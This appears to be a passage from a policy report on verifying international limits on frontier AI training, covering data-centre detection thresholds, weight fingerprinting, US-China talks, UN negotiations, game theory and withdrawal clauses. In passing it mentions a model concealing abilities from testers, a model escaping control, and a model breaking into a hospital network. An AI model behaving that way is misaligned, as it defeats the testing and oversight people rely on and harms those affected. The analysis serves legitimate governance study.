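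Satellites reliably find facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100s, because facilities of that size need unusually large cooling equipment. In one analysis, a classifier found every such facility in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller facilities, because there are so many more to check. Worldwide, there are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

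A limit on training therefore becomes harder to police as it gets stricter. This table shows roughly how large a site would have to be to reach several proposed limits in three months, assuming the same 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second and one kilowatt for each chip:

| Limit in FLOP | H100s needed | Power | Above the satellite level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.3 MW | No |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 MW | No |
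| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW | Yes |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 320 MW | Yes |

A violator could train for a year with about a quarter as many chips, which would also bring a run of 10²⁶ below the 10-megawatt level. More efficient chips would have a similar effect. Drafters therefore face a trade-off, because a limit of 10²⁷ is much easier to check than one of 10²⁴ but allows far more powerful models.

Public sources leave large gaps even when nobody is trying to hide chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so the other 85% are not necessarily secret. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If those were all equivalent to H100s and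 somehow in one place, they could perform 10²⁷ calculations in a month.

Deliberate concealment makes the estimates worse. According to the paper, nobody could then rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. But the paper's 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study that used open sources, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. If chip tracking works, inspectors also have to search only once, for the chips that existed when the agreement began.

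Two of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Aguirre, set compute limits but include no measure for finding hidden sites. The comparison does not cover legal objections, commercial secrecy or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Any of these could stop inspections long before technical limits did.

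### Why compute checks cannot settle a capability question

Astra's two puzzle scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from the same model with the same training compute. An inspector who had verified every calculation in its training could not have predicted which score it would get. Measuring compute also reveals little about a model's training data. Baker and colleagues accept that verifying a technical rule does not show that the rule reduces the danger.

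Compute checks can also help capability testers confirm which model they have. A dishonest developer might submit a weaker model for testing and deploy a stronger one. To prevent this, inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights at the end of training. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file containing the weights. Testers would check that their copy had the same fingerprint, and inspectors at the data centre would later do the same for the model in use. Any further training would change the fingerprint and could require new tests.

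A combined system would still leave much unchecked. Inspectors might miss a small site training an efficient model, and a government might refuse them entry to military data centres. Their register would not cover ordinary consumer chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave outside their analysis. Testers could miss an ability they had not thought to look for or one the model concealed. People could also run stolen or published weights on computers that inspectors have no reason to visit.

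## Getting states to join and keeping them in

Inspectors can count chips and testers can examine models only where a government lets them in. No treaty yet requires a government to admit either group. The United States and China also disagree about whether an international body should have any role in the inspections or testing.

### Twenty countries ask for a threshold body

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes three requests:

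1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

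The third request goes further than the Seoul ministers did in 2024 because it ties thresholds to an institution and to an action that institution would take. It is still modest, since the signatories ask states only to "explore" the idea, and the body would call a meeting rather than delay a model. The first request has a different weakness, which is that it asks companies for mandatory testing when only a law can impose that.

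The first signatories include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders of the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India are not among them, though other leaders can still sign. The signatories' governments have few frontier developers to regulate, but some have other kinds of influence. For example, the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and Singapore has data centres that foreign companies rent.

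### What Washington and Beijing say they want

The United States objects to international control of AI as such. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump repeated the point at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, opposing "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At home, his administration relies on the White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

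China says it wants the UN to have the central role in AI governance, according to a foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In 2025, Beijing also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. China risks little by supporting the UN while the United States blocks a strong UN role. A better test of China's position would be whether it let foreign experts examine a Chinese model, which its general statements do not commit it to doing.

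Trump's objection does not rule out a deal between two countries. The day after his meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he told reporters that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when they would be negotiated.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

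American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but reached no agreement. They tried again in September 2026, during trade consultations that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. A few days later, Trump and Xi established a regular dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

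The two governments described the agreement in nearly the same words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House referred to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council referred to AI and promised the exchange "in November 2026". Neither text mentions thresholds.

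The channel had no starting date. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the governments also left open which incidents would justify using it and what information they would share. A threshold agreement would have to settle both. If a Chinese company's model broke into an American hospital's network, the US government would want to know which model did it and whether copies were still running, but a communication channel does not oblige anyone to answer.

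Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised expectations before the Shenzhen meeting by saying that a dialogue there would share testing methods and create the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods would be a useful start toward the kind of joint measurement that helped settle the dispute over nuclear test yields.

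The presidents discussed AI when they met on 19 November, but it is not established that officials held a separate session of the dialogue that month. Bessent and Trump announced two results. One was the principle, which Bessent described to CNBC, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The other was Trump's promise of joint guardrails. Details of the incident channel were still to come on the day of the meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

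VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported Xi as saying more generally that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new principle extends that agreement but doesn't limit what a developer may build or release.

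### The United Nations and the problem of consensus

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research on AI's risks and benefits. It cannot prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. When the Assembly approved the members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

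Such a panel could help with a threshold by judging whether a proposed test measures what it is supposed to. But it has no right to demand a model, and its findings would carry less weight in the United States, which voted against it.

Negotiating binding rules at the UN is harder still, as the talks on autonomous weapons showed in November 2026. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

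Early in the five-day conference, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the week:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
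| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

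The final text does not settle whether the instrument will be binding. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening it, though he says it was Russia that held out against the word "negotiate" to the end. He wanted a treaty and relies partly on hallway reports of closed meetings, so his account of motives deserves some caution. The change in the wording is easier to confirm. The majority kept making concessions to win two governments' consent, and each concession became the starting point for the next.

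An AI agreement negotiated in the same way would probably lose its numbers first, because they are the easiest thing to object to. But adopting a treaty without consensus can leave it short of the ratifications it needs. In 1996 India blocked a complete ban on nuclear tests at the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty still isn't in force, because 44 named states must ratify it and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have either not ratified it or withdrawn their ratification.

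The nuclear test ban treaty's drafters got around one state's veto, but then gave 44 states a veto by requiring all of them to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. An AI treaty could instead take effect once its rules covered a set share of the world's frontier developers or advanced chips. No single small state could then block it, though the United States probably still could, and perhaps China. Later changes could be decided by a large majority vote, as parties to the chemical weapons treaty can do for its lists of controlled chemicals. This would also prevent one government from keeping an outdated threshold in place.

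### When restraint pays

Governments that fear the same danger may still refuse a limit because they expect a rival to ignore it. A simple model shows when that expectation is reasonable.

Suppose the United States and China each choose either to respect a limit on the most capable models (restrain) or to ignore it (race). A state that races alone gains 10 points from its lead, and the other loses 10. Racing also endangers both states, for example through a model that escapes control or helps terrorists. If only one state races, each loses 15 points from the expected harm. If both race, neither gets a lead, and each loses 20 points from the expected harm, because the second racer adds less danger than the first.

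| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | US 0, China 0 | US −25, China −5 |
| **United States races** | US −5, China −25 | US −20, China −20 |

If China restrains itself, the United States does better by doing the same, since a payoff of 0 is better than −5. If China races, the United States loses less by racing too. China faces the same choice, so both restraining and both racing are stable outcomes, but restraint is much better for everyone.

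Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. Given the figures above, they are right as long as each government expects the other to keep its word. But the conclusion depends on how the danger compares with the value of a lead.

Suppose a government thinks the expected harm is only 4 points if one state races and 6 if both do. Racing alone then brings a gain of 6 instead of a loss of 5. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states race and end up at −6 when they could have had 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and appeals to shared interest do not solve it. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", which suggests he is closer to this view than to the first.

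#### Good faith and checking

The other doubt is whether China can be trusted. Bessent argues that American companies have to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. People who hold such views doubt that Beijing would stop at an agreed limit, and they can add that if Beijing passed the limit in a hidden data centre, nobody could reliably find it.

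Chinese officials also have grounds for doubt. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 even though inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. It also announced new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

The model can show how much trust an agreement would need. If q is the probability that China restrains itself, then with the first set of figures the United States can expect −25(1 − q) from restraint and −5q − 20(1 − q) from racing. Restraint is better when q is above 50%, and a government that thinks China will probably cheat will put q below that.

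Now suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a violation early enough for the United States to resume racing before it falls behind. If the United States holds back and China cheats, the United States then loses an average of 21 points instead of 25. To justify restraint, it needs to be only about 17% confident that China will comply, down from 50%.

Inspection also changes the prisoner's dilemma. With the second set of figures, a state that cheats gains 6 points if nobody notices and loses 6 if the other side finds out in time and joins the race. Cheating therefore loses points on average once the chance of detection is above one half.

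The strength of the objection about good faith therefore depends largely on whether restraint can be checked. Arms control between enemies has long relied on such checks. The difficulty is detecting violations early enough. Finding a secret training run after it has finished would not help much, because the state could have copied the model by then.

The table also leaves out the gap between the two states. Finke works from an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A common limit would stop the United States first and let China catch up. American negotiators would therefore want either something in return or a limit somewhat above today's best models, since their own companies would reach it first.

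### Countries outside the agreement

A country that stays out can offer developers a place to do what the parties forbid. A company can train there without moving, by renting chips in a local data centre over the internet. To prevent this, the treaty would have to cover each party's companies wherever they train, as well as all training on its territory.

Parties will also be less willing to hold back while a non-party catches up, and a single serious competitor outside the agreement may be enough to bring it down. A small country with a few thousand chips is less of a threat to a limit on very large training runs, though the threat grows as training becomes more efficient.

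#### How long a limit on closed models would last

Openly released models create a similar problem inside the agreement. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and can filter requests or cut off a user, but anybody can download an open model's weights, remove the refusals and run the model in any country.

Suppose a treaty restricts only closed models, and the best open models are about four months behind them, roughly the estimated lag in 2026. On 1 March 2027, a company finishes a closed model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and the treaty bars the company from releasing it until it has adequate filters. An open model with the same ability could appear around 1 July. If an expert panel takes 60 days to examine the closed model's filters, about half of those four months will have passed before the panel decides.

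The four-month estimate could be too low or too high. Many leading open models are Chinese, so if Chinese models trail American ones by seven months, the date would be nearer 1 October. Some open developers also train their models on the answers of closed ones, and would progress more slowly if the best closed models were unavailable. But estimates of the lag usually rely on general tests, and a specialised open model could match the leaders sooner in one dangerous subject.

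The value of a few months' lead depends on the danger. Software companies could use a powerful closed model to find and repair flaws before an open model let everyone look for them. Four months would help much less against a new pathogen, because vaccines and protective equipment for a whole population take longer to prepare.

A lasting agreement would therefore have to restrict the release of weights for models above the threshold, whoever published them. China may find that hard to accept. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A limit on open releases would mostly constrain Chinese companies, and a limit on closed models would mostly constrain American ones, so each government would have something to trade. Poorer countries would lose free access to the strongest models and would want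 something in its place.

### Rewards for joining and penalties for staying out

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer could enter into force only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so no state had to act alone. It also barred trade in those chemicals with non-parties, much as the chemical weapons treaty does for chemicals on its own lists. Even so, China and India did not join until 1991 and 1992, after richer members had agreed to a fund to help developing countries pay for phasing out the chemicals. Every UN member is now a party.

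The fund seems to have mattered a great deal, but companies had substitutes for the chemicals, which made the sacrifice fairly small. There may be no substitute for a frontier AI model, so either the reward or the penalty would have to be much larger.

For most countries, the obvious rewards are access to advanced models, computing time and help with testing. Offering these would fit the Call for Control's request that oversight not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. The supplier should lend them where it can, because a government that hands over chips cannot easily get them back, whereas a data centre operator can cut off a customer who breaks the rules.

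The United States already controls access to chips, but for a different purpose. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that a rule announced on 16 November requires licences for shipping advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule aims to stop Chinese companies from using the chips in other countries' data centres. Shipments to Singapore need licences even though its prime minister signed the Call for Control. Under a treaty, the United States could ease licensing for countries that registered their chips and admitted inspectors. That would reward them for joining and help inspectors find undeclared training.

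Chips are a less promising reward for China. Trump has suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might be available to Chinese buyers in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. The best chip China can now buy under licence is the older H200, and Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few because they want to build their own. Beijing will concede less for American chips if those companies need them less. Selling China better chips would also help it train a forbidden model if the agreement failed. An agreement could allow sales only to declared sites, but American critics would ask what happens to the chips if China later expels the inspectors.

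Other trade penalties, like the loss of a certificate, work best against smaller countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that Beijing had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but that the suspension was about to expire. American industry needs these minerals, so a trade penalty against China for staying out of an AI treaty could hurt both sides. It might also make China less willing to talk.

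Rewards and penalties also differ in when they cost money. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that promises are expensive when they succeed, while threats are expensive when they fail. If 100 countries join for the sake of subsidised computing, somebody has to pay for all 100, including those that would have joined anyway. A threat to cut off trade costs nothing if everyone joins, but carrying it out is very expensive if a large economy refuses. A sensible agreement would offer most countries rewards and reserve trade penalties for those that shelter forbidden training. Neither is likely to bring in the United States or China, whose decisions will depend mainly on whether each believes the other will keep to the limit.

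### Leaving the agreement

Governments are more willing to join a treaty they can leave. If the text has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally allows a state to withdraw only with the other parties' consent, unless the parties meant to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state can also claim a fundamental change of circumstances, but the conditions are strict. Finke thinks they might be met if a non-party gains a realistic chance of overtaking the members. A clear exit clause would be better than arguing over the right to withdraw during a crisis.

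Withdrawal clauses usually require notice, and often reasons. A state may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of its notice remained. Many governments rejected this, and Finke notes that the United Nations still does not recognise the withdrawal. A treaty on AI should specify whether a state that suspends its notice must give full notice again before leaving.

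#### Where four months comes from

Finke bases his notice period on the case that would worry members most. A country outside the treaty, previously far behind, has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. A member that wants to stay ahead must no longer be bound by the limit by the time the data centre is ready.

One proposal would require members to give four months' notice before withdrawing, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a non-party starts building on 1 January and finishes on 1 May, a member that gives notice on 1 January can leave on 1 May. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, four months is at the 28th percentile, so most had longer notice periods.

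The calculation assumes that the member discovers the project as soon as construction begins. If its intelligence agencies notice the building site on 1 March, the member remains bound until 1 July, two months after the rival can begin training. But a four-month construction time is close to the worst case. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site, which uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, takes 12 months. A member that noticed such a site after two months would no longer be bound six months before it opened.

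Finke assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict a non-party's growth in computing power. If an international register tracked new chips, members might learn of the danger before construction began, and the treaty could safely require longer notice. Faster construction would be a reason to require shorter notice.

The remaining members need time too. As with a fixed expiry date, a state that plans to leave could spend its last months as a member preparing for a very large training run. The treaty should therefore keep inspections and training limits in force until the day the state leaves, and require it to declare any new sites. The treaty could also end the state's access to shared computing as soon as it gives notice, so that it would lose more by leaving suddenly.

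None of this can stop a powerful government from leaving. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice. It left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Trump has two years left in office, so China has to consider what his successor might do with any agreement he signs. An informal promise of guardrails would be easier to abandon than a treaty. A notice period gives the other members time to persuade the state to stay, tighten export controls or prepare to leave as well.
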